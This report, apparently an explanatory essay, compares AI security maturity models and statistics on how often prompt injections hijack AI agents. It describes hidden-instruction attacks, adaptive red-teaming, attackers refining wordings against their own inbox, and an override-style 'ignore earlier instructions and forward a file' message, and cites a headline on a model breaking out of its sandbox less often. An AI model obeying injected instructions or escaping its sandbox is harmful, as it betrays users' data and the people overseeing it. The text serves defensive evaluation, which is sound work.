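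The indicators are therefore a sample. That keeps the assessment short, but a company that knows which practices are in the sample can put those in place and neglect the rest. The alliance also lets organisations replace an indicator with one of their own if it represents the same level. Mogull (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)*, reports that when the model came out, its general structure had attracted more than 600 comments in public review, but the indicators, which determine an organisation's level, had not yet been publicly reviewed.

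The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, offers a much shorter assessment, *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026). It takes about ten minutes and has 15 questions, five each on protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and governing AI. Respondents who cannot point to a document, policy or metric must score themselves at stage 2 or below, out of five. This is a good rule, but respondents have to apply it to themselves.

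SANS also tries to stop a strong area from hiding a weak one. The overall stage may not exceed the governance stage by more than one, and it may not exceed the lowest of the three areas by more than one. If P, U and G are the stages for protecting, using and governing AI, and R is the weighted average, the result is:

final stage = min(R, G + 1, min(P, U, G) + 1)

A company that scores 5 for protection, 5 for use and 2 for governance averages 4 if the weights are equal, but the caps reduce its score to 3. The cap based on the lowest of the three scores is always at least as strict as the governance cap, because the lowest score can't be higher than the governance score. The governance cap is therefore redundant, unless SANS rounds the two caps differently.

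A more serious problem is that the caps compare whole areas. Suppose a company scores 5 on four of the five protection questions and 0 on the fifth, which covers testing AI systems against attacks such as prompt injection. If the area's score is a plain average, the company gets 4 for protection and no cap applies. Conversely, a company that scores 5 for both protection and governance may score 1 for use because its security team uses no AI. This limits its final stage to 2, even though it might be very well prepared to release an email assistant. The Cloud Security Alliance's model deliberately leaves out the security team's own use of AI, so "level 2" means different things in the two models.

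OWASP's second model, from its *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, is specifically about agents and comes closest to a rule for releases. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) describes it, an organisation first places its agent in one of six adoption tiers, from AI tools that staff use without approval (AT0), through assistants that a vendor controls (AT1), to agents that run code (AT4) and agents that the organisation built itself (AT5). It then rates its governance from 0 to 3. At level 2, it has formal policies, a named owner and human approval for high-impact decisions, but monitors only periodically. At level 3, it monitors continuously and can stop an agent immediately.

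A coloured grid shows which combinations match. Ariel Fogel, who helped lead the work, told an audience in June 2026 not to "operate in the red cells." An organisation in a red cell should either invest in safeguards designed for agents or cut the agent's permissions and autonomy until the existing safeguards are enough.

That advice is sound, but the tiers are a poor measure of danger. AT5 depends on who built the agent, so it includes both a harmless summariser and an agent with access to the payroll. The email assistant is AT5 for the company that makes it and probably AT1 for a law firm that buys it, though a hijacked assistant could send out the same files in either case. If its maker removed file search, the assistant would be much safer but still AT5.

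The broadest of the five models comes from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government. *The MITRE AI Maturity Model and Organizational Assessment Tool Guide* (Bloedorn, Kotras and colleagues, 2023) sets out 20 dimensions of AI adoption in six groups. Security and privacy share a single dimension. Each dimension has one multiple-choice question and a list of sample evidence.

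Because Bloedorn and colleagues want to help organisations adopt AI successfully, the top level of their culture dimension describes an organisation that embraces AI throughout the enterprise. An organisation can therefore rise by using AI more widely, which also gives attackers more targets. In the testing dimension, acceptance criteria first appear at level 4, along with audits of test results. That would be late for the email company, which wrote its criteria before its first test.

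| Model | Scale | What it covers | Evidence | Bearing on a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP AI Maturity Assessment | Levels 1 to 3, above a level 0 | Eight areas, from responsible AI to operations | Interviews and documents, or a fuller audit | Secure deployment and testing are among the practices |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Levels 1 to 5 | Twelve categories of the security programme | Logs, configurations, registers, decision documents | No verdict on a single project; governance includes who may approve AI uses |
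| SANS Institute | Stages 1 to 5 | Protecting AI, using it for defence and governing it | Stage 2 at most without a document, policy or metric | One question covers checks on bought-in models before deployment |
| OWASP model for agents | Governance 0 to 3, against six adoption tiers | How well governance fits each agent | Policies, a named owner, logs and live monitoring mark the levels | In a red cell, improve governance or cut permissions |
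| MITRE, by Bloedorn and colleagues | Levels 1 to 5 | Twenty dimensions of AI adoption | Sample evidence for each dimension, such as test results | Acceptance criteria appear at level 4 of testing |

### RAND's security levels

RAND's five security levels for protecting model weights depend instead on which attackers an organisation can withstand. *Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, says that level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 stops cybercrime groups or insiders, and level 5 is for an organisation that is a state's priority target. Even level 5 does not guarantee protection, since *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which develops that level into a fuller standard, defines it as security that "could plausibly thwart" an attack by such a state.

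To decide which safeguards each level needs, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including hacking, bribery and military takeover. The experts estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation using each method would be to succeed against an average technology company. They gave separate scores for five categories of attacker, from the weakest to the strongest. RAND then generally assigned each safeguard to the lowest security level whose matching attackers scored above 1 for the method it guards against. Eight methods scored 1 for the three weaker categories but higher for at least one of the two strongest, so an organisation worried only about ordinary criminals can leave out the special defences against them.

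A company at maturity level 4 may still be at level 4 after thieves rob it, because the level describes its practices and the robbery has not changed them. By contrast, if ordinary criminals steal the weights from a laboratory that claims RAND's level 3, the claim was probably wrong. A RAND level is more useful to promise because a break-in can count against it in this way.

That evidence is hard to collect in advance, however. A laboratory can hire testers to imitate a criminal gang, but hardly a foreign intelligence service at full strength. In practice it will claim a level because it has the recommended safeguards, and those recommendations rest on judgement. RAND's experts agreed much more closely about weak attackers than about strong ones. RAND also thought its estimates might be too low, because states keep their best methods secret and most of their operations never become public.

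Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept this approach in their later work on the know-how behind AI models, with 44 methods of attack and five levels. Their framework describes the security an organisation would probably need to protect a particular piece of knowledge from a particular kind of attacker. The organisation decides which attackers to prepare for.

The email company holds no model weights, so RAND's levels matter to it mainly when it chooses a laboratory. They would not help with its main risk, prompt injection, because RAND included only injections that make a system run code. But the company could copy RAND's method by naming the attacker that its assistant must withstand, and a customer would learn more from that than from a maturity level. The attacker might be a criminal who can send any number of emails and reword them at will, but has no access to the company's servers.

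### Scoring incident response for the email assistant

Suppose an assessor scores the invented company on the SANS question about incident response. At stage 2, an organisation applies its general incident process to AI. At stage 3, it has procedures specifically for AI, a clear division between security and reliability teams, and logs that link each step an agent takes. At stage 4, it can also reconstruct the reasoning behind an agent's decisions and tracks how long it takes to detect and fix AI incidents.

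The assessor begins by interviewing the head of security and two engineers, and then asks to see the evidence for what they said.

| What staff said | What the assessor found |
|---|---|
| A written procedure covers a hijacked assistant and names the team in charge | An unapproved draft, which names an engineer who has left |
| Engineers can reconstruct why the assistant did anything | Logs of every message sent and file opened, with nothing to link an action to the email that triggered it |
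| The company tracks how long it takes to detect and fix AI incidents | Figures for website failures only |
| Somebody can switch the assistant off at any hour | A night drill that took 70 minutes, because the engineer on duty had to wake a manager for permission |

An assessor who believed the interviews would put the company at stage 4. The SANS rule on undocumented claims would cap it at stage 2 until it produced documents, and those documents confirm stage 2. The interviewees need not have lied. The head of security had read the draft procedure and assumed somebody had approved it, and the engineers thought the logs were complete because they had never tried to trace a hijack through them.

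The 70 minutes before the switch-off matter more to the release decision than the drop from 4 to 2, because the company's acceptance criteria allow only 15 minutes. At the highest hijack rate those criteria permit, an attack spread over a day on all 50,000 users would cause about 12 hijacks in 70 minutes, compared with two or three in 15.

The SANS description of stage 3 contains no time limit. The company could therefore reach stage 3 by approving its procedure, settling which team is responsible and adding the missing links to its logs, even if the engineer on duty still had to wake a manager before acting. If it only gave that engineer the authority to act alone, it could pass the next drill in ten minutes but would remain at stage 2. Giving the engineer that authority would do more for users on the day of the release. The better logs would help later, when the company needs to find out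 which users a hijack affected and what the assistant sent.

### Whether a higher score means fewer incidents

A maturity score would be much more useful for a release decision if organisations with higher scores went on to have fewer or smaller incidents. Nobody has had even a year to check this for the newest AI maturity models, because the Cloud Security Alliance published its model in May 2026 and OWASP published its model for agents in June.

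The case for the levels rests largely on expert judgement. Specialists drafted and revised the alliance's indicators, and the sentence explaining each one is an argument, which may well be right, that certain things usually occur together. Bloedorn and colleagues started from a review of commercial maturity models and from the appraisal methods of the Capability Maturity Model's successor. They also cite statistics from a 2020 study by MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG, in which companies that built up their AI infrastructure, talent and strategy were 19% more likely to gain significant financial benefits from AI. This is a reason to expect maturity to help a business profit from AI, but not to expect fewer break-ins.

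Older security maturity models are not necessarily better evidence. The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), for example, records which software security practices the participating firms have adopted. A firm can use it to find practices that most of its peers have adopted and it has not. But a practice may be common because it prevents attacks, because auditors ask for it, or because firms copy one another, and the number of adopters doesn't show which reason applies.

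Testing a maturity model by comparing scores with incident records could easily give the wrong answer, because a high-scoring company may notice more of its incidents. Suppose one company has a high score, suffers ten hijacks and notices nine of them, while another has a low score, suffers 40 and notices four. The high-scoring company would record more than twice as many incidents despite suffering a quarter as many. This is a particular danger for AI agents, because a successful prompt injection may look like an ordinary action by the user's own assistant.

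Maturity scores can be misleading in other ways. Large companies can afford the staff who raise their scores, but they also attract more attackers. A company often spends heavily on security after a bad breach, so its score rises because of the incident. Two companies with the same score may also differ greatly in their exposure, if one runs a single agent that drafts replies and the other runs 50 that can spend money.

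The comparison would also need many organisations. Suppose that 10% of low-scoring organisations have a serious AI incident in a given year, and that 5% of high-scoring ones do. A study would need about 435 organisations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. All 870 would have to agree to an outside assessment and then report their incidents honestly.

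A cheaper and probably better test would use simulated attacks instead of waiting for real ones. Researchers could score a group of organisations from evidence, plant the same simulated hijack in each one, with its consent, and time the response. They would then know about every hijack, including those that nobody noticed. If organisations at stage 4 for incident response did not react faster than those at stage 2, the score would have failed to capture what it most directly describes. The test would not show whether the scores predict how often attacks succeed, which depends much more on the model and its permissions.

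Until a company has seen such results for the maturity model it uses, it should use its score to identify what to improve, and should not lower its estimate of the residual risk because the score went up.

### How many organisations assess AI tools before deployment

The debate about levels concerns organisations that already examine the AI they use, and many don't. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 64% of organisations said they had a process for assessing the security of AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier. Of all organisations, 40% review their tools periodically, 24% assess them only once, and roughly a third had no process for checking AI security before deployment. Yet 87% of respondents said AI-related vulnerabilities were the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025, so many of those who did not check must have known about the danger.

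According to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*, the survey had 804 respondents in 92 countries, including executives, academics and public-sector security leaders. People who answer a survey about cyber security probably take more interest in it than the average manager, so the true share of organisations with a process may be lower than 64%. A different mix of respondents may also account for some of the 27-percentage-point rise since 2025, though the rise is too large to dismiss.

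The more important limitation is that a respondent who reported having a process could mean anything from a security engineer spending a week attacking each new tool to a purchasing officer emailing the vendor a form. The 24% that assess a tool only once are a particular worry with AI, because the vendor may since have replaced the model behind it.

### A minimum level before release

A company could make a certain maturity level a condition of every release. The best argument for this is that an organisation's practices matter most after testing ends. Testers can measure how often hostile emails hijack the assistant in the week before release, but only the company can detect a new attack three months later and warn the users whose files it took. If the company keeps no usable logs, it will not know about the attack, so a low hijack rate in testing offers little reassurance.

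A minimum also helps customers. A small law firm cannot test an email assistant properly, but it can ask each maker for evidence of its maturity level and compare the answers. A required level gives the security team some leverage before release, too. Managers who want to launch in March have a reason to pay for better logs in January, whereas after the launch they will want the engineers to work on new features.

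The objections are strong, though, and the most obvious is that organisations score themselves. The people who fill in the form often want the release to go ahead, and most of the questions leave room for a generous reading. In the blog post *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis*, Saleme complains that OWASP's model for agents ignores who validated the claimed level. He thinks other maturity models share this fault. This is a little unfair to the Cloud Security Alliance, which lists what an assessor should look at, and to OWASP's own AI Maturity Assessment, which has a fuller audit. But requiring evidence doesn't make an assessment independent, because a project manager can collect genuine documents and still choose the ones that support the higher level. If a release depends on the score, somebody outside the project should decide the score.

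The Cloud Security Alliance chose its indicators because they usually accompany other good practices. Once a launch depends on reaching a certain level, a company has a reason to adopt the indicators without those practices, so the indicators are no longer good evidence of them. The score may also underrate small companies. A team of six people who talk every day can respond well to an incident with very little paperwork, but would score badly. The alliance thinks that levels 2 to 3 may be right for smaller organisations at the start, and that no level is right for everyone.

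Above all, an organisation's score is the wrong kind of evidence for judging one of its systems. The email company would have the same score whether it was releasing a tool that suggests subject lines or an assistant that can send out private files. It might reasonably release the tool at stage 2 and refuse to release the assistant even at stage 4. OWASP's model for agents at least compares the organisation's governance with the agent in question, which makes it the best of the five to consult before a release, despite its odd tiers.

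These objections are good reasons to reject an overall minimum level. They leave the original argument standing, because somebody still has to notice an attack and stop it. The email company can deal with both by requiring the few practices on which this particular release depends, and by having somebody outside the project check them. For the assistant, it requires three:

- The logs link every action to the email that the assistant was processing at the time.
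- The engineer on duty may switch the assistant off without asking anyone.
- The company has passed an unannounced night drill within the 15 minutes that its criteria allow.

An average can't hide a failure in any of these. If the logs are not ready by the planned date, the company can postpone the release or follow OWASP's other suggestion and cut the assistant's permissions. If the assistant only drafts replies for now and has no access to the user's files, the company has less need to trace a hijack quickly.

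## Measuring how often attacks succeed

The email company also has to measure how often a hostile email takes control of the assistant. In the invented example, its testers send 1,200 hostile messages to dummy inboxes, and 12 of them make the assistant do something the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve their goal, which here is 1.0%. The assistant fails the test because the company's limit is 0.5%. But the same assistant could have scored far lower or far higher, depending on what the company counted as an attempt, who wrote the messages and how often each attacker could try again.

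### What counts as an attempt

A large public contest shows how much the method of counting affects the measured success rate. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which the security firm Gray Swan ran with several AI laboratories and government AI institutes from Britain and the United States. Over three weeks, 464 participants tried to hijack agents built on 13 models by hiding instructions in material the agents would read. In one scenario, participants had to trick an agent sorting a user's mail into marking an email about a contract deadline as read.

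Participants could try an attack, watch the agent's response and revise the wording before submitting anything to the judges. Excluding duplicates, they made 271,588 attempts and 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues used attempts, which is the better choice for a defender because a real attacker's failed drafts also reach the model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

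The success rate is much higher when counted by scenario. Participants' attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, or 35%. The 0.5% may matter most to someone who regularly receives small amounts of hostile mail from strangers, but a company with one valuable secret and one determined enemy should care more about the 35%, since that enemy needs to succeed only once.

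The measured success rate also depends on what counts as success. In most of the contest's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of cases, nearly twice its official rate, but in roughly half of those it gave the user some sign of what it had done. The email company's definition is broader than the contest's because it counts every unwanted action, whether or not the user could notice.

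### One attacker with many attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all of k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt. As with xAI's one-in-20 limit, a low success rate per attempt offers little protection against a persistent attacker.

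The formula can be badly wrong because it assumes that attempts are independent, which they rarely are. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts a 38% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 99% chance in 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

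The likely reason is that some targets are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks never succeed on half of all inboxes and succeed 2% of the time on the other half. The average success rate is still 1%, but after 100 attempts on each inbox, the attacker has broken into only about 43% of them, because more attempts don't help with the hard half. If each target's own success rate stays fixed, differences between targets can only bring the result below the formula's prediction.

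An attacker can learn from failed attempts, so the hundredth email may be much better than the first. Attackers can also practise before contacting a victim, because anyone can open an account with the email company, try hundreds of wordings on their own inbox and send only the best one to strangers.

That makes the average over all wordings a poor guide to a mass attack. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks that had succeeded in the contest, those that had beaten a Claude or GPT model beat the same model again at least half the time. If a wording worked that reliably on real inboxes, sending it to all 50,000 users would produce at least 25,000 hijacks, compared with 500 at a 1% rate. The higher estimate is probably too pessimistic, because contestants could see the conversation they were attacking, and it is harder to tailor an attack to a stranger's inbox. The company should still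 run an inexpensive check by sending each of the 12 messages that worked to several hundred different test inboxes. This would show whether any of them works nearly everywhere, which would be a much bigger problem than 12 messages that each worked once by chance.

### How many tests are enough

Another test of 1,200 messages of the same kind would probably not produce exactly 12 hijacks again. A 95% interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If the true rate were at the lower end, a test of this size would produce 12 or more hijacks only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, 12 or fewer would be equally rare. For 12 out of 1,200, the range is about 0.5% to 1.7%. The company's criterion requires the upper end to be below 0.5%, so the assistant fails by a wide margin, and even the lower end is slightly above the limit.

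If the true hijack rate were 0.5%, the chance of seeing no hijack in n messages would be 0.995ⁿ, which drops below 5% at about 600 messages. So 600 clean tests are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.5%. Dividing three by the number of clean tests gives the approximate upper limit on the rate at that confidence level. The company uses a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves only 2.5% beyond each end, so it needs about 740 clean tests to pass, as it worked out when it wrote its criteria.

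In a test of 1,200 messages, the assistant passes if it is hijacked at most once. An assistant with a true hijack rate of 0.25%, half the limit, would pass only about one time in five. Raising its chance of passing to four in five takes around 5,000 messages. A company that wants a fair chance of passing should aim for a rate well below its limit or run a larger test.

A company should not repeat a small test until the assistant passes. An assistant whose true attack success rate is exactly at the limit has at most a 2.5% chance of passing any one test by luck, but up to a 22% chance of passing at least one of ten. Testing again after a real change to the assistant is reasonable, provided the company reports every test it ran.

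These calculations treat the 1,200 messages as independent, which they seldom are. Suppose the testers wrote 40 messages and made 30 variations of each. If variations of the same message tend to succeed or fail together, the test provides less information than its size suggests. Statisticians estimate the effective number of tests by dividing the actual number by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With 30 variations per group and a modest correlation of 0.1, the 1,200 messages provide about as much information as 308 independent ones. The company would therefore learn more from testing 40 new ideas than from testing another thousand variations of the old ones.

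### Anthropic's results with and without safeguards

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures of this kind, from a November 2025 test of the extension that lets its Claude models operate a web browser. An automated attacker, which combined techniques already known to work, had 100 attempts in each test environment, and Anthropic measured the share of attacks that succeeded among those the model encountered. With no added safeguards, 8.0% of these attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5. With the safeguards from the extension's first release, the rate was 7.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. New safeguards, including better classifiers that scan web content for hidden commands, reduced it to 1.4%. Anthropic wrote that a rate of about 1% is still a meaningful risk.

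Each figure came from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. At 100 attempts per environment, each probably covers only a few dozen environments. The drop from 7.6% to 1.4% is still convincing, but with so few environments, the 1.4% could easily change with a different set of web pages.

Anthropic's 2026 figures come mainly from its system cards, the documents it publishes with each new model describing its tests. The results depend heavily on what the agent is doing. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, VentureBeat reports that no attack succeeded in a coding environment over 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

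Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports results for three kinds of work. The table shows the results for the model in "thinking" mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it acts.

| Kind of work | Scenarios | Attempts in each | Successful attempts, without and with safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once, without and with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 200 | 7.03% and 2.09% | 57.5% and 37.5% |
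| Operating a computer through its screen | 14 | 200 | 7.14% and 5.11% | 50.0% and 57.1% |
| Browsing the web | 129 | 10 | 31.5% and 0.5% | 62.8% and 3.9% |

The safeguards worked very well for browsing. They helped with coding, though an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded in more than a third of scenarios. They made little difference when the model was operating a computer. The apparent rise there, from 50.0% to 57.1% of scenarios, comes from one scenario out of 14, in which the attacker failed all 200 times without safeguards and succeeded once in 200 attempts with them. Anthropic notes this in a footnote and finds no statistically significant change.

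Opus 4.8 is more capable than the previous model, Opus 4.7, but sometimes easier to hijack. With safeguards on, the share of single attempts that succeeded rose from 0.61% to 5.11% in computer use and from 0.43% to 2.09% in coding. The safeguards closed the gap between the two models only in browsing, where the newer model did better, although Anthropic's summary says that they close it in practice. Even the browsing comparison is biased towards Opus 4.8, because the testers had developed their attacks against Opus 4.7. An upgrade like this should end the email company's acceptance early.

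Later models have done better. On a Gray Swan benchmark, 0.2% of single attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5, released in July, and 2.0% of attackers succeeded when given 15 attempts, according to the system card passage in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The figures for Opus 4.8 were 0.5% and 5.5%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no browser attack succeeded across 129 scenarios.

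The headline overstates the result. Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.8% in similar scenarios. The Opus 4.8 test also used 129 scenarios. If they were the same ones, Anthropic tested Opus 5 against attacks devised for a model two versions older. The improvement is probably real, since the Gray Swan benchmark also shows it, but the result doesn't show that attacks no longer work.

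Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the document. But it refused malicious requests from its own users less often than any other model in the comparison. A team that wants to prevent misuse as well as prompt injection needs both results.

### Fixed test sets and adaptive attackers

The simplest way to test a defence is to collect attacks that have worked before and count how many still work. This takes little effort to repeat, so it is useful for checking that a new version has not become worse. But it makes the defence look stronger than it is, because developers may have trained their model on those attacks or similar ones, and a real attacker who finds them blocked will try something else. An adaptive attacker sees how a defence responds and changes the attack accordingly.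 *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that adaptive attacks could get past defences that had seemed to stop nearly every attack in their developers' own tests.

The contest data show how large the error can be. When Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, and ran them against Opus 4.5, none succeeded. A company that built its test set by attacking a weak model would therefore have measured a success rate of zero for Opus 4.5, even though people attacking Opus 4.5 directly broke it in 13 scenarios. The 44 attacks in the set that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. If a company can use only a fixed set, it should collect its attacks from the strongest model it can.

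Anthropic had the same problem with its own tests. By the time it tested Opus 4.8, its earlier automated browser attacks almost never worked. It then hired professional red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and their new attacks produced the 31.5% in the table. For coding, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, at first found nothing that worked against Anthropic's latest models. Gray Swan and Anthropic trained a stronger version on older Claude models. Although the models being attacked had not become weaker, that version broke Opus 4.8 in 57.5% of coding scenarios within 200 attempts.

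An adaptive test can overestimate the risk from real attackers. Gray Swan trained that attacker on the same 40 scenarios it later attacked, and contestants in the Arena knew the exact action they had to provoke, which a criminal would first have to work out. But contestants had only one turn to influence the agent, whereas a real attacker can send a second email that builds on the reply to the first. An adaptive test measures what particular attackers achieved with the resources they had, so the email company should record who attacked the assistant, for how long and with what knowledge. It should not take a failed attack as proof that no better one exists.

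For the same reason, 1,200 messages written in advance are a weak test of the assistant. The company could keep them for routine checks and hire a few skilled people to spend two weeks attacking the assistant. What these people find will be more useful than a 95% interval for their success rate. That interval will mean little, because they will choose their targets and repeat what works, so their attempts will not be a random sample.

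### From a small test to a large deployment

A company may test a thousand messages and then process a billion after release, so behaviour too rare to appear in the test can become routine. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) proposes a way to estimate the frequency of such behaviour before release.

One prompt may draw out a dangerous answer once in a million runs and another once in a hundred. "Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" therefore estimates each prompt's probability of working, instead of recording only whether it worked, and then focuses on the few prompts with the highest probabilities. The highest probability rises in a regular way as more prompts are tested, and the paper extends that trend to the number of prompts expected after release. In experiments on behaviour such as giving instructions for making dangerous chemicals, the forecasts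 held for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as had been tested.

Suppose the email company tries this with 1,000 wordings of a hostile message. In a typical batch of ten, the best wording hijacks the assistant 0.01% of the time. In a typical batch of 100, the best succeeds 0.1% of the time, and the best of all 1,000 succeeds 1% of the time. Each tenfold increase in the number of wordings has raised the best success rate tenfold. If that continues, the best of 10,000 will work 10% of the time, and an attacker who finds it and sends it to 50,000 users can expect 5,000 hijacks.

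On these invented figures, the average wording would work less than 0.01% of the time. A test that sent each wording once would almost certainly record no hijacks, so the assistant would pass its criterion. This is the strongest reason to look at the best attacks as well as the average.

To measure a probability of 0.01% by trial, the company would have to run the same message tens of thousands of times. A laboratory can sometimes calculate the probability from those its model gives to each possible next token, but a company that rents a model may not have access to these token probabilities.

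The forecast can also be wrong. It assumes that prompts after release will resemble those in the test, but skilled attackers look for ones that don't. In the Arena, successes mostly accumulated at a steady pace, but for several models the pace picked up between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had discovered an effective strategy and were reusing it. Extending the trend from the first 4,000 attempts would have predicted too few successes for those models. The forecast also depends on a few extreme results, so one unusual wording can shift it a lot, and a new model or tool makes it obsolete. If the forecast predicts trouble at 50,000 users, the company should believe it, but a reassuring forecast does not replace continued monitoring.

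### Harm, response time and wrongly blocked email

A success rate counts every successful attack equally, however much harm it does. For the email assistant, one hijack may add an odd sentence to a summary and another may send a user's tax papers to a stranger. The testers should therefore sort the 12 hijacks by what the attacker gained. The company faces a different decision if one of them sent out a file than if all 12 only spoiled a summary. Even if none of the 12 leaked a file, the company cannot conclude that leaks never happen, because a sample this small is still consistent with about a quarter of all hijacks causing one.

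The total harm also depends on how long an attack continues. If hostile emails arrive at a steady rate r and succeed with probability p, the expected number of hijacks before the company stops the attack is:

r × p × (time to detect + time to stop)

Multiplying the expected number of hijacks by the average harm per hijack gives the expected harm, which the company can try to express in money. Suppose two assistants each receive 50,000 hostile emails spread over a day. Attacks on the first succeed 0.4% of the time, but nobody notices until the day is over, so it is hijacked 200 times. Attacks on the second succeed 1% of the time, but its maker detects and stops them within 15 minutes, after about five hijacks. The second is far safer against this attack, even though only the first has a success rate below the company's 0.5% limit. If the attacker instead sends all the emails within a minute,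 the first is safer, because no team can react in time and the second is hijacked 500 times compared with 200 for the first.

To measure how long it takes to detect an attack, the company needs to run unannounced ones, like its night drill. It cannot count on users to report attacks, since the Arena's successful attacks generally left no trace in the agent's final answer.

The remaining drawback of a safeguard is that it blocks some harmless material. Testers call these errors false positives. Suppose the assistant's 50,000 users receive a million emails a day, of which 100 are hostile. A filter that catches 95% of hostile emails and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would stop 95 attacks and about 10,000 ordinary messages, so more than 99% of what it blocked would be harmless. Users would soon learn to override the filter, even when it had blocked a hostile email.

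Developers adjust their safeguards to block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards against misuse took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the two models' safeguards equally robust. If so, most of the earlier blocks added no security. But a fall in blocks is an improvement only if a test also shows that attacks have not become easier, since switching the safeguards off would eliminate blocks too.

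A test set can hide a filter's false positives if its harmless material is too easy to recognise. In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) built a set of 14,719 web pages, some with attacks and some without, and put harmless elements that look like attacks into both kinds. A filter that reacts to suspicious-looking words will therefore block harmless pages and score worse. They also criticise many existing systems for not letting the operator choose how many false alarms to tolerate. Perplexity, which worked on the study with Purdue University, sells a browser agent and promotes its own filter in the paper, but the test design is sensible. The email company should include in its own test set genuine messages that resemble attacks, such as a manager's email that tells the reader to ignore her earlier instructions and forward a file.

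### OWASP's vulnerability score

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is an attempt to combine all this into one number for agents. It builds on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale from 0 to 10 on which security teams rate the severity of ordinary software flaws. CVSS considers factors such as how hard a flaw is to exploit and whether it exposes private data. OWASP adds a rating of the features that can make a flaw worse in an agent, including its freedom to act without approval, its access to tools and its memory of earlier sessions.

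AIVSS corrects a shortcoming of the older scale, because the danger of a prompt injection depends heavily on what the agent is allowed to do. A security team with 40 open weaknesses and time to fix ten could reasonably use AIVSS to decide which to fix first.

The scoring system is much less suitable for deciding whether to release. Its ratings are judgements on a scale, so a score of 8 does not mean twice the expected harm of a 4. It also doesn't start from a measured success rate. If the email company cut hijacks tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, the score might hardly change, because the assistant would have the same tools, memory and autonomy as before. A score for a single vulnerability is also poorly suited to recording how long the company takes to stop an attack or how much email it wrongly blocks, because these depend on its whole operation.

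With a combined score, a good result on one factor can also offset a bad result on another without anyone noticing. The executive who signs the acceptance would do better to see the results separately: the success rate with its interval, the worst thing a hijack did, the time to detect and stop it, and the share of harmless email blocked. She can then refuse to sign because of any one of them.

### Comparing developers' figures

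The email company would also like to use published rates to choose its model. The figures below, all for Opus 4.5, show why this is difficult.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Successful attempts | 0.5% |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Scenarios broken at least once | 35% |
| Anthropic's browser test, new safeguards | Successful attacks among those the model met | 1.4% |
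| Anthropic's browser test, no safeguards | The same | 8.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Success with one strong attack | 4.7% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Success within 100 attempts | 63% |

A developer could truthfully advertise the 0.5% while a competitor cited the 63%, which is also accurate. Developers also differ in what they test and how they report it. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* points out that OpenAI, in its system card for GPT-5.5, gave a robustness score, where higher is better, for attacks it already knew about and for only one kind of connection. Anthropic gave success rates, where lower is better, for new attacks on several kinds of work. Subtracting OpenAI's score from 100 would not make the two comparable, because the attacks were different.

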